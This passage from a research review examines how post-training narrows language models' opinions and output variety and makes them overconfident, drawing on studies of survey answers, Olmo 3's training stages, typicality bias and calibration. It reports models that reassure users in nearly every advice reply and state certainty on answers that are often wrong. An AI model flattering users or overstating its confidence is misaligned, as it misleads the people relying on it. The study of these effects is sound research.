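Surveys also often require a model to choose an option. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that used this test on language models, and ten of them had instructed the model to pick an option. Without that instruction, the four OpenAI models they tested gave only one valid answer in 248 attempts. Even the most compliant model, the same version of Mistral, failed to choose on about a quarter of the propositions. With the instruction, the GPT-3.5 models chose at least 80% of the time, while the GPT-4 models still almost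 never did. When the researchers let models write freely instead, the models' positions changed again.

Santurkar and colleagues measured only the probabilities that models gave to the listed answer letters in OpinionQA, so a tendency to decline in prose would not show up in the results. This probably explains why tuned models put as little as 1–2% on the option to refuse, even though developers had encouraged them to stay out of contentious issues.

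*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by arguing that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. The evidence above is consistent with this. Mistral and GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings, although the distance between their extreme positions was greater than that between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. An average over 62 propositions can establish which way a model leans, but this instability makes an estimate of how often the model takes one side of a given question much less reliable.

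### Newer models, and the difference between predicting and voicing

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, covering survey opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and ratings of jokes. The models had to predict how a described group's answers were split among the options. A perfect match scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

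The researchers also tested the instruction-tuned versions of 13 base models. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as people's answers spread out, and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which for two options means a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more evenly divided questions, tuning made the predictions worse. A statistical analysis split tuning's effect on the overall score into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from better instruction following, and a loss of 1.74 points from narrower answers.

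This is what we would expect if tuning sharpened majorities, and it appears in many more models than OpinionQA covered. But Hu and colleagues read the base models' answer probabilities directly and asked the tuned models to write out percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B. The tuned models were therefore estimating a population's answers rather than giving their own. A model could correctly write that 60% of Americans support a policy and still answer in favor every time it is asked the question directly.

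The researchers chose written percentages because these matched people much better than the tuned models' own answer probabilities did. That finding is arguably more relevant to amplification than the main score, because a tuned model's answers can misrepresent how divided people are even when the same model can describe that division fairly well. The base models' advantage on divided questions may also come partly from giving the options similar probabilities, as ada's high scores probably did.

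Tests of more recent models show a smaller lean than the 2023 results might suggest. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro descriptions of people and had them answer survey questions as those people. They measured how far the answers shifted from those of real respondents toward the kinder or more socially approved option. The average shift was 0.027, where zero means no difference from real respondents. The shift was largest for avoiding harm (0.066) and presenting oneself in a good light (0.059), and negligible for emotional gentleness. Instruction tuning increased the shift at four of five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of models.

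Answers can span a narrow range even when their average shifts only slightly. The researchers therefore rewrote the descriptions to make the people selfish and tolerant of harm, and had three models play them. On harm avoidance, helpfulness to others and social approval, the answers still didn't fall below the average for real respondents, although the models could play people who were kinder than average.

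In the same three models, the lean was strongest when the model answered as itself, weaker when it played a role, and weakest when it predicted someone else's choice. Tests based on prediction, including SimBench, may therefore understate how one-sided the models' default replies are.

### Free replies

A user who asks about gun control usually gets several paragraphs, which may contain more than one opinion. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two standards for such replies. Under distributional pluralism, a model's replies take each position about as often as people do, and amplification is a failure to meet this standard. Under Overton pluralism, named after the "window" of views that a society considers reasonable, each reply covers the range of those views. If six positions cover that range, a model that lists the same six in every reply meets the second standard, even though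 its replies don't vary in the opinions they present.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three contested questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented their view. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views, and counted a viewpoint as covered by a reply if the people who held it gave the reply an average rating of at least 4.

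On average, a reply covered 39% of the viewpoints on a question. Covering just one would have scored 17%, which implies about six viewpoints per question, so the typical reply satisfied two or three groups. Weighting the groups by size raises coverage to 48%, so larger groups felt represented somewhat more often than smaller ones.

That is a mild tilt toward the majority, much weaker than if the models simply stated the majority's view. Replies that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have had a weighted score of 52%. Seven of the eight models scored lower, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The researchers suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether a reply represents them, making an average of 4 harder to reach. Replies that briefly mention every position might also earn a 3 from everyone and so cover nobody.

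Combining the best of all eight models would have covered 69% of viewpoints, so the models didn't all satisfy the same groups. This is in slight tension with a 2026 study led by Röttger, which according to *Narrowing the Horizon* found that models from different providers converge on similar political stances. Both results can be true if the models lean the same way but emphasize different arguments. The test can't measure how much a model's replies vary, because participants judged only one reply per model to each question.

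A model's score for viewpoint coverage depends partly on who proposes the views and judges which are defensible, according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey also stresses that automated judges need checking on perspectives they may not recognize. Coverage also depends on the level of detail measured. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and models. When told to write as various people, Gemini 2.5 raised 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the combinations of judgments that made up a reviewer's overall perspective.

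In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models covered fewer of the claims people made in online discussions once the user had stated a belief. They broke people's answers into separate claims and counted how many a model's reply included. Two users with opposite opinions may then each receive a narrow reply that looks like collapse, even though the replies would look varied if pooled.

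Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested ways to make chat models voice more varied opinions. Yao put 100 open-ended questions from real users to seven models, usually collecting 20 replies per question, and measured how far apart the opinions in the replies were. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference. A single sentence assigning an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, produced most of the increase in spread achieved by any persona. Adding age, race and location did not reliably increase the spread further and reduced it in some models.

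So at least part of the narrowness comes from the models' default voice, not from a limit on what they can write. Yao's main experiment had no human comparison, so it doesn't show how narrow the default is by human standards, or whether 20 invented teachers and nurses disagree about the same things as real ones.

### Reassurance in almost every reply

The most lopsided recent figures come from personal advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro replied to 1,280 situations people had described on Reddit with the replies the community favored. The study sorted replies into five approaches. The most common was to comfort the person while supporting their ability to decide for themselves. The others were to challenge the person constructively, give neutral practical help, indulge them,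 or be merely harsh.

The comforting approach made up 46% of the human replies and between 91% and 99.8% of the models'. The effective number of approaches, which is 5 if a source uses all five equally and 1 if it uses only one, was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted the replies by approach. Using other models as judges changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

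Unlike the repeated answers in Park's experiment, these numbers measure how often the models failed to change their approach when the circumstances changed, since each situation was new. An approach to giving advice also isn't an opinion on a disputed question, though choosing to comfort someone rather than challenge them often implies a view of who was right.

The study includes some evidence about training from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released each stage. The comforting share was 27% in the base model, 70% after supervised fine-tuning, 78% after DPO and 74% in the final version, so most of the rise came before any preference optimization. Reassurance increased after training according to all three judge models, but the overall variety of approaches declined according to only one, GPT-5.4-nano.

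Kumar and colleagues then trained Olmo to imitate the human replies, which restored the variety. They asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank the results without knowing their source. The raters ranked each imitating model above the original only about a quarter of the time, probably because the imitations were often cynical or indulgent. Raters who would themselves give many kinds of advice could therefore still prefer the reassuring reply nearly every time, in which case optimization would exaggerate their preference only slightly.

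### Is a neutral answer a majority view?

Many assistants now respond to a contested question by summarizing the arguments or saying they have no opinion. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 replies in which models had failed to pick an option. In 95 of them the model emphasized that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Only six were refusals to answer. A model that always replies this way is completely uniform in its behavior, but it is not obvious whose view its replies represent.

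A middle position can be very unpopular. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on whether the government should tighten gun control or protect gun rights. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepted regulation while affirming the right to bear arms. A model that always gave the mixed answer would seriously misrepresent public opinion, but it would be exaggerating a minority view rather than the majority's.

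A multiple-choice survey can record a model as holding an opinion when the model declines to give one. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It gave a probability of 67% to "depends on the situation" and 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", an answer chosen by about 31% of Americans and about 31% of Russians. The survey counts "depends on the situation" as a moral position, but in its written reply the model chose that option and then added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgments.

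An overview that takes no side can still favor one through what it includes. On a question about carbon emissions, the reply from OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority who wanted regulation, while that from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick represented only a minority concerned about the economy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their coverage scores with another study's ratings of political slant, and found that models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). They conclude that sounding neutral is different from representing people. The distinction is sound, but the correlation is based on seven models and could easily be due to chance.

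Neutrality may also come from a decision by the developer. Meta said that it wanted Llama 4 to articulate both sides of contentious issues without favoring either. If raters follow such a policy almost unanimously, a model that always gives an overview matches their ratings. If the raters were divided about neutrality, the same behavior could be amplification. For example, if 60% of them preferred an overview, 40% wanted a straight answer, and the trained model gave an overview 99% of the time, the amplification ratio would be about 11. That ratio would apply to a preference about how an assistant should answer, not to an opinion on the question.

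## Where in training does variety disappear, and are the raters the cause?

Comparing a released model's answers with the public's shows how uniform the model's answers are, but not when in training they became uniform. Knowing the timing helps identify the cause. If most of the variety is gone by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before developers usually introduce raters' comparisons, then exaggerating the majority's preferences in those comparisons can't have caused most of the loss. Researchers have argued about the timing since 2022, starting with a mistake about which model had gone through RLHF.

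### A diagnosis that named the wrong method

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, even at a temperature of 1, saying that there was no one answer and each person must decide. It often gave its next word a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into gibberish.

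Janus blamed RLHF, then added a correction after several sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply, reports that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The reply also tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and found no fixation on 97. Across four prompts that asked for a random number, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models.

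That test covered only the spread of probability over a single number. Commenters objected that a model can have many options for each word and still produce the same outcome, such as ending every story with a wedding party. One of them found the poems of text-davinci-003 much more alike than those of text-davinci-002.

The correction doesn't rule out the raters as the cause either. If OpenAI chose the training samples for their high ratings, people's judgments shaped text-davinci-002 through supervised fine-tuning. So the stage at which variety disappears identifies the cause only if we also know where the training examples came from.

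In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared SFT, best-of-N selection and RLHF more systematically. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, RLHF made summaries less varied, both among replies to one prompt and across different prompts, but they found no meaningful difference on general instructions. Later studies found that the main loss of variety occurred at DPO for story writing and at SFT for reasoning problems. These studies used different models and data, so they couldn't separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its inputs.

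### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison because its training stages were released separately. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions with about 7 billion parameters each. They used 15 sets of prompts, covering summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and questions about values, and sampled 16 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

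The versions belong to three families. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The main measure of variety uses a separate model to turn each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average distance between the lists for the 16 replies, where 0 means that all the replies have the same meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's score remained after each stage, on all 15 sets and on 500 prompts from PRISM, the collection of conversations with people whose demographics were recorded.

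| Stage | Think, all tasks | Think, PRISM | Instruct, all tasks | Instruct, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 38% | 25% | 62% | 35% |
| After DPO | 34% | 22% | 39% | 24% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 22% | 34% | 22% |

In the Think family, SFT removed 62 points of variety and DPO only four. The developers started Instruct from the Think model after SFT, when variety had already fallen to 38%, not from the base model. A second round of fine-tuning raised it to 62%, and DPO then lowered it to 39%, so DPO mostly removed variety that the second round had just restored. DPO looks much more important in Instruct than in Think if SFT's loss is measured from the base model, because the losses are then 38 points for SFT and 23 for DPO.

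On PRISM prompts, both families ended with 78% less variety than the base model, and most of the loss came before DPO. Converting the same distances into an effective number of different replies gives about 4.6 for 16 samples from the base model and about 1.6 for 16 from either final model. The final Think model said much the same thing in more varied wording. Its score for the number of distinct phrases, corrected for length, was 0.74, up from 0.24 in the base model.

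Kumar and colleagues' results on personal advice fit this timing, since most of the growth in Olmo's comforting replies also came at SFT.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but this may be because they had changed little, rather than because reinforcement learning is harmless. On a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first try, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One version trained for longer on code became far better at programming without losing overall variety, so improvement doesn't always narrow a model. In the Instruct family, however, reinforcement learning removed 37 points of variety on the same mathematics problems.

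It is hard to say how much of this concerns opinions. An essay for closing the city centre to cars and an essay against it share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the distance between them may be small. Two essays in favour could be further apart if one is about air quality and the other about shops. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives a model has lost.

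The researchers also tried a measure closer to opinion. A classifier judged whether one reply implied or contradicted another, and a score above 1 meant that contradictions outweighed agreement. On PRISM prompts, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The researchers took this as a sign that Instruct had narrowed in its positions as well as its phrasing, while Think still contradicted itself, perhaps from real variety of views and perhaps from incoherence. The differences are small and the method is crude. The classifier was trained on single sentences, but the replies averaged about 700 words. The researchers matched sentences by position, comparing first with first and second with second, so two replies that made the same points in a different order could look unrelated.

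### Preference data that nobody rated

Most of Olmo 3's preference data didn't come from people, and the timing would weigh against human raters even if it had. According to the developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), they had two models reply to each of 200,000 prompts for Think. Without comparing the replies, they always counted the one from Qwen3 32B, a capable open model, as better than the one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. For Instruct, they added pairs that a GPT model had judged. In the reinforcement learning stage, programs checked the answers to mathematics and coding problems, and Qwen3 32B scored open-ended replies between 0 and 1.

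A model can lose more than three quarters of its variety on questions about values without its training exaggerating the majority view of a pool of human raters, so uniform answers alone are poor evidence that a commercial model's training exaggerated its raters' views.

This method can even produce a majority opinion that no group of people held. Suppose 90% of the large model's replies support closing the city centre, and 60% of the small model's do. The large model's reply supports closure and the small model's opposes it in 36% of pairs (0.9 × 0.4), and the reverse happens in 6% (0.1 × 0.6). When the two replies disagree, the one labelled as better supports closure 86% of the time (36 / 42), although the developers only wanted to reward better reasoning.

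Olmo 3 doesn't show that human ratings are harmless in models that do use them. Ratings could remove more variety, or remove it earlier if the SFT examples came from highly rated samples. Olmo may also have picked up some raters' preferences indirectly, by imitating GPT-4, which wrote some of Instruct's training examples and had itself gone through RLHF. Nobody has measured how much of Olmo's uniformity came from this imitation.

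### Copying a few teachers

Karouzos and colleagues think the large early loss came from the narrow range of examples. Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If those two answer a question in nearly the same way, a model that imitates them well will too. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including three generations of GPT models. After training on them, the model regained about 24 of the 62 points it had lost.

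That recovery is suggestive, but the two sets of examples differed in other ways. Instruct's examples left out the reasoning and included calls to outside software. A fairer test would hold the prompts and the number of examples fixed and vary only the number of teachers.

Some individual results also differ from the averages. The researchers say that Think's two teachers can't represent the range of perspectives that questions about values call for, but Instruct, which had broader sources, ended up losing exactly as much variety on PRISM prompts. On WildBench, a collection of users' requests, Instruct was less varied than Think directly after SFT. The researchers conclude that the choice of examples affects when and how sharply a model narrows more than how narrow it ends up.

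Many models often write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A rater reading one such story would have no reason to object to it, since the repetition is visible only across many stories.

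However, imitation doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people by dividing the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. If people split evenly between two options, two people's answers match half the time. If a model splits 90 to 10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so its ratio is 1.64. A ratio below 1 means that the model's answers are more varied than people's.

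The experiments covered four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, compared with human-written programs, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. That extra variety was in the structure of the programs, though, so it is weak evidence of how a model treats a disputed opinion. After enough supervised fine-tuning on human answers, the typical ratios moved close to 1, some from above and some from below. Supervised fine-tuning, which removed most of Olmo's variety, can thus restore variety when the examples are as varied as people are.

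### A shared taste for the familiar

Raters could also narrow a model's output without having a majority opinion on anything, through typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, conventional text over equally good but less usual text. In 2025, a group led by Zhang (not the Zhang whose team studied disputed comparisons) proposed this bias as a root cause of mode collapse. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the group found that raters tended to favor replies that a base model was more likely to produce, even when the replies were equally correct.

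The optimum formula shows how such a taste would work. Suppose that familiarity adds α times the logarithm of a reply's probability under the reference model to the reward *r* that the reply would otherwise earn. The trained model's probability for a reply *y* is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r(y)/β)

Training therefore raises the reference model's probabilities to a power. If α = 0.1 (a value chosen only for illustration) and the reference model makes one of two equally good replies twice as likely as the other, the more likely reply gains 0.07 in reward, so raters prefer it 51.7% of the time. Few people would notice this in the ratings. But training turns the reference model's split of 67 to 33 into 80 to 20 at β = 0.1, and about 2,000 to 1 at β = 0.01.

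Here, training sharpens the reference model's distribution rather than the raters', which differs from exaggerating the majority view in a pool. The raters might be evenly divided about the city centre while each slightly prefers a reply that sounds familiar. The result would then depend on how the training text usually discusses the subject.

The favored position needn't be the most common one in that text. Suppose the reference model supports closure in 60% of its replies, spread evenly over 60 wordings, and opposes it in the other 40%, split evenly between two. Each opposing reply is then 20 times as likely as each supporting one. With α and β both at 0.1, opposition rises from 40% to 93%. A stock sentence such as "there is no one answer" might have spread this way, although nobody has shown that it did.

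Recruiting more raters wouldn't remove the small preference for familiar text, because nearly all raters share it. If half the pool likes formal replies and half likes casual ones, those preferences cancel, and they cancel more exactly among 4,000 people than among 40. But averaging doesn't remove a shared preference, so a larger pool would only measure it more precisely. A representative sample wouldn't help either, since the public presumably has the same preference. The remedy would have to change the instructions, the comparisons or the training objective.

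This explains Olmo 3 at best indirectly, because people didn't compare the replies. The GPT judge may favor familiar text, as people do, but it contributed only some of the pairs for one family, and most of the variety on questions about values had already disappeared by then.

The group that proposed typicality bias also proposed verbalized sampling as a way around it. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that usually gives the same joke then has to produce four others. The technique requires no retraining, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for collecting varied training data.

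Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested how often models repeat character names by having 20 models write stories in four languages, 44,782 in all across the methods they compared. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. The researchers also had the models write stories with blanks for the names, propose several sets of names with probabilities, and fill the blanks from one set. That reduced the repetition by 89% on average. Penalizing names that had already come up raised the reduction to 95%. Banning the most overused names worked badly, because the models began overusing other names.

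The stated probabilities may contribute little to such gains. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one list, on questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 93% coverage, compared with 78% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. The main benefit probably comes from asking for many answers at once, so that the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

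Either way, the model could still give the missing answers, much as tuned models could describe how public opinion divides while giving one-sided answers themselves. This doesn't establish that typicality bias caused the answers to go missing, because a model whose answers had narrowed from copying two teachers could respond to the same prompt in the same way.

### Were the missing answers worth keeping?

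Some of the variety that training removes comes from bad replies. A base model may wander off the subject, repeat itself or get the answer wrong, and all of this raises its score for variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested the view, which they associate with Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), that the loss is mainly quality control. They used six tasks where a program can check the answer, and compared the variety among all 16 replies with the variety among the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the correct replies would be as varied as before.

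| Task | Share of the lost variety also missing among correct replies |
|---|---|
| Following precise format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics, three sets | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Completing program functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Nearly all the lost variety on one set of programming problems consisted of errors, but hardly any of it did on format instructions. These figures are rougher than they look. The researchers' published averages for the final models imply a share of more than 60% for MBPP, and they don't explain the difference. The calculation also covers only problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 tries, which for the base model will tend to be the easier ones.

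More variety can come with worse quality, as it did in summaries of Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning, to see whether the reasoning format was what made the answers alike. On the Reddit summaries, the variety score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse. A judge model preferred them to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. Karouzos and colleagues report that the change restored variety on no task, which fits their results on PRISM prompts, where the score barely moved from 0.091 to 0.102, but not their results on the Reddit summaries.

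The opposite happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Think lost 79% of the base model's variety there, and its first answer was right 8.6% of the time, against 10% for the base model. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell from 28.5% to 19.3%, so training didn't mainly remove wrong answers.

The same calculation is impossible for questions about values, where the loss of variety is most worrying, because they have no answer key. A judge model preferred Think's replies to the base model's on 94% of PRISM prompts, and Instruct's on 91%. Many of the base model's replies were presumably poor, so some of the 78% loss must be an improvement. Measuring how much would require discarding the replies that don't address the question, sorting the rest by position, and comparing the shares before and after training. If the base model opposed closing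 the city centre in 40% of its sensible replies and the final model did so in 2%, the removal of poor replies would be a weak explanation for the drop.

### Why do rival companies' models sound alike?

*Artificial Hivemind*, the 2025 paper that collected 25 ratings for each reply, also reports that models of many families and sizes give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. If each company's model exaggerated the views of its own small pool of raters, the models should sometimes disagree, because small pools differ by chance.

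How often the companies' models should disagree depends on how evenly the public is divided. Suppose five companies each recruit 40 raters at random from a public that is 55 to 45 in favor of closing city centres, and each model adopts the majority view of its pool. Each pool has a majority in favor about 68% of the time, so all five models take that side only about 15% of the time. If the public is 70 to 30 in favor, all five take that side about 97% of the time. Small pools would therefore produce agreement on lopsided questions anyway, but agreement on many closely divided questions would suggest that the companies have something in common.

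Different developers' base models learned from overlapping text on the web. Their raters may share a taste for conventional writing, and some have come from the same suppliers, such as Upwork. Developers also train models on each other's output. Olmo 3 learned from QwQ, DeepSeek and GPT models, and its preference data came largely from Qwen, so these models could resemble each other even if their raters had different tastes.

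Character names are a useful case because hardly any rater would have a considered view about them. Names such as Elara and Elias recur in stories by models from different companies. But the models converge only partly. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that each model overused its own mix of names, and that the mix changed with the language of the story.

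## Does the model also sound surer than its raters were?

Researchers measure how sure a language model is either by the probability it gives an answer or by how confident its wording sounds. Probability also largely determines how often a model repeats an answer, so overconfidence on factual questions and one-sidedness on contested ones could have the same cause. Wording is a separate measure, and raters may affect it even on subjects they have no opinion about.

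### Probabilities before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, researchers group answers by probability and find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

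The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The base model's calibration error was 0.7 percentage points, and the post-trained model's was 7.4. The two versions did about equally well on exams, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

An error of 7.4 points is compatible with severe overconfidence in the chosen answer if OpenAI averaged over all four options. OpenAI plotted the probabilities of all four, not just the one the model preferred. Suppose a model always put 100% on one option and was right 85% of the time. Its probabilities would be 15 points too high for the chosen option and 5 points too low for each of the others, an average error of 7.5 points.

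*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated. If a base model's high probabilities were too high, scaling them down would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should make that adjustment. Preference optimization has no such correction. Suppose a base model gives 60% to one of two answers on each of 1,000 factual questions, and that answer is correct on 600 of them. If the reward model has no more information than the base model and also favors the more likely answer by 60 to 40, training at β = 0.1 raises that answer's probability to 99%. The model is still right on 600 questions, but its calibration error rises from zero to 39 percentage points.

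Some comparisons of training stages point to preference optimization as the cause. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B, an open model, were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in several ways on the same data. SFT produced well-calibrated probabilities, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

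The Qwen experiment built its preference pairs from correct answers instead of raters' preferences. On classification tasks, the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected one was a wrong label picked at random. For mathematics and trivia, the rejected reply was an empty string. Since the correct answer was preferred in every comparison, the best-fitting reward gap had no upper limit. DPO could therefore make the model overconfident without exaggerating a disagreement between raters or learning their dislike of hedging.

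However, *BaseCal* (2026) reports that overconfidence arises in instruction tuning, a form of SFT, as well as in RLHF. Vicuna is a version of Meta's first Llama model fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. It got 59% of MMLU questions right with an average confidence of 76%, while the original Llama model got 58% right with an average confidence of 58%. Vicuna's developers used no preference comparisons, although the ChatGPT replies it imitated came from a model trained with RLHF.

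Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can have a similar effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 became more confident in its replies when trained with GRPO, a common method for such tasks, and that the difference in probability between right and wrong answers shrank. The model's probabilities rose even when the researchers trained it only on words that had earned no positive signal, although this training should have lowered them.

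*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) links overconfidence to preference collapse, arguing that the collapse carries over to questions with a right answer. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) also reports that post-training made models overconfident and less varied. Overconfidence and reduced variety would also occur together if training sharpened all of the model's output distributions, regardless of what the raters thought.

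Few figures are available for commercial models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Some of those questions were no doubt easy. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities, GPT-4o's calibration error was below 5 points on every benchmark, so the raw values still helped to distinguish answers that were more likely to be correct from those that were less likely. No before-and-after figures for the leading closed models of 2026 seem to be public.

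### Confidence that the model states

Users of a chat assistant usually see words rather than probabilities, and the two can imply different levels of confidence. In 2023 tests of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, the confidence models stated when asked was typically better calibrated than their probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. But stated confidence can still be much too high.

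In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested two open models before and after preference optimization, asking each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after answering commonsense questions. The tuned versions mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, while the earlier versions' scores varied more.

To look for a cause, the researchers gave reward models two copies of the same reply, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 added at the end and one with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when the original dataset marked the reply as worse. When the researchers gave the worse of two different replies the high score and the better one the low score, the reward models picked the worse reply much more often than they had without the scores.

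Leng and colleagues also write that RLHF worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell on four of six question sets when the model answered directly, and on five of six when it reasoned first. Accuracy generally improved, which narrowed the gap between confidence and correctness.

Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much RLHF changed the model's stated confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, RLHF raised the confidence of Llama's direct answers by only about one percentage point on average. Confidence had little room to rise. On school mathematics problems, the model already claimed about 98% confidence before RLHF, though it was right only 12% of the time. Most of its stated overconfidence was therefore present after SFT, before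 the biased reward model had any influence.

The conversational format may be part of the reason. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a fundamental mechanism of miscalibration. It could occur even if raters didn't prefer confident replies.

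### Do raters mark down hedged replies?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how language models use phrases such as "I'm certain it's" and "maybe it's". They put 284 exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 different prompts. The models rarely used such phrases unless a prompt asked for them or for step-by-step reasoning. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

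A model can sound sure just by leaving out hedges. In a trivia game about little-known capitals, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that claimed certainty. They relied on hedged openings only about 10% of the time.

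The researchers then scored similar openings with a reward model from OpenAssistant. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those that claimed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. They also searched four datasets used to train that reward model, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, the hedged text won 9% less often than the plain one. Claims of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked confidence.

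The bias in the ratings was small. A 9% difference means the plain text won 52% to 55% of the time, depending on how the percentage is calculated. If the reward model's scores have their usual meaning, its gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that the plain opening would win 99.7% of the time. The reward model may have greatly exaggerated a weak preference, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the scored replies stopped before giving an answer, unlike ordinary training examples.

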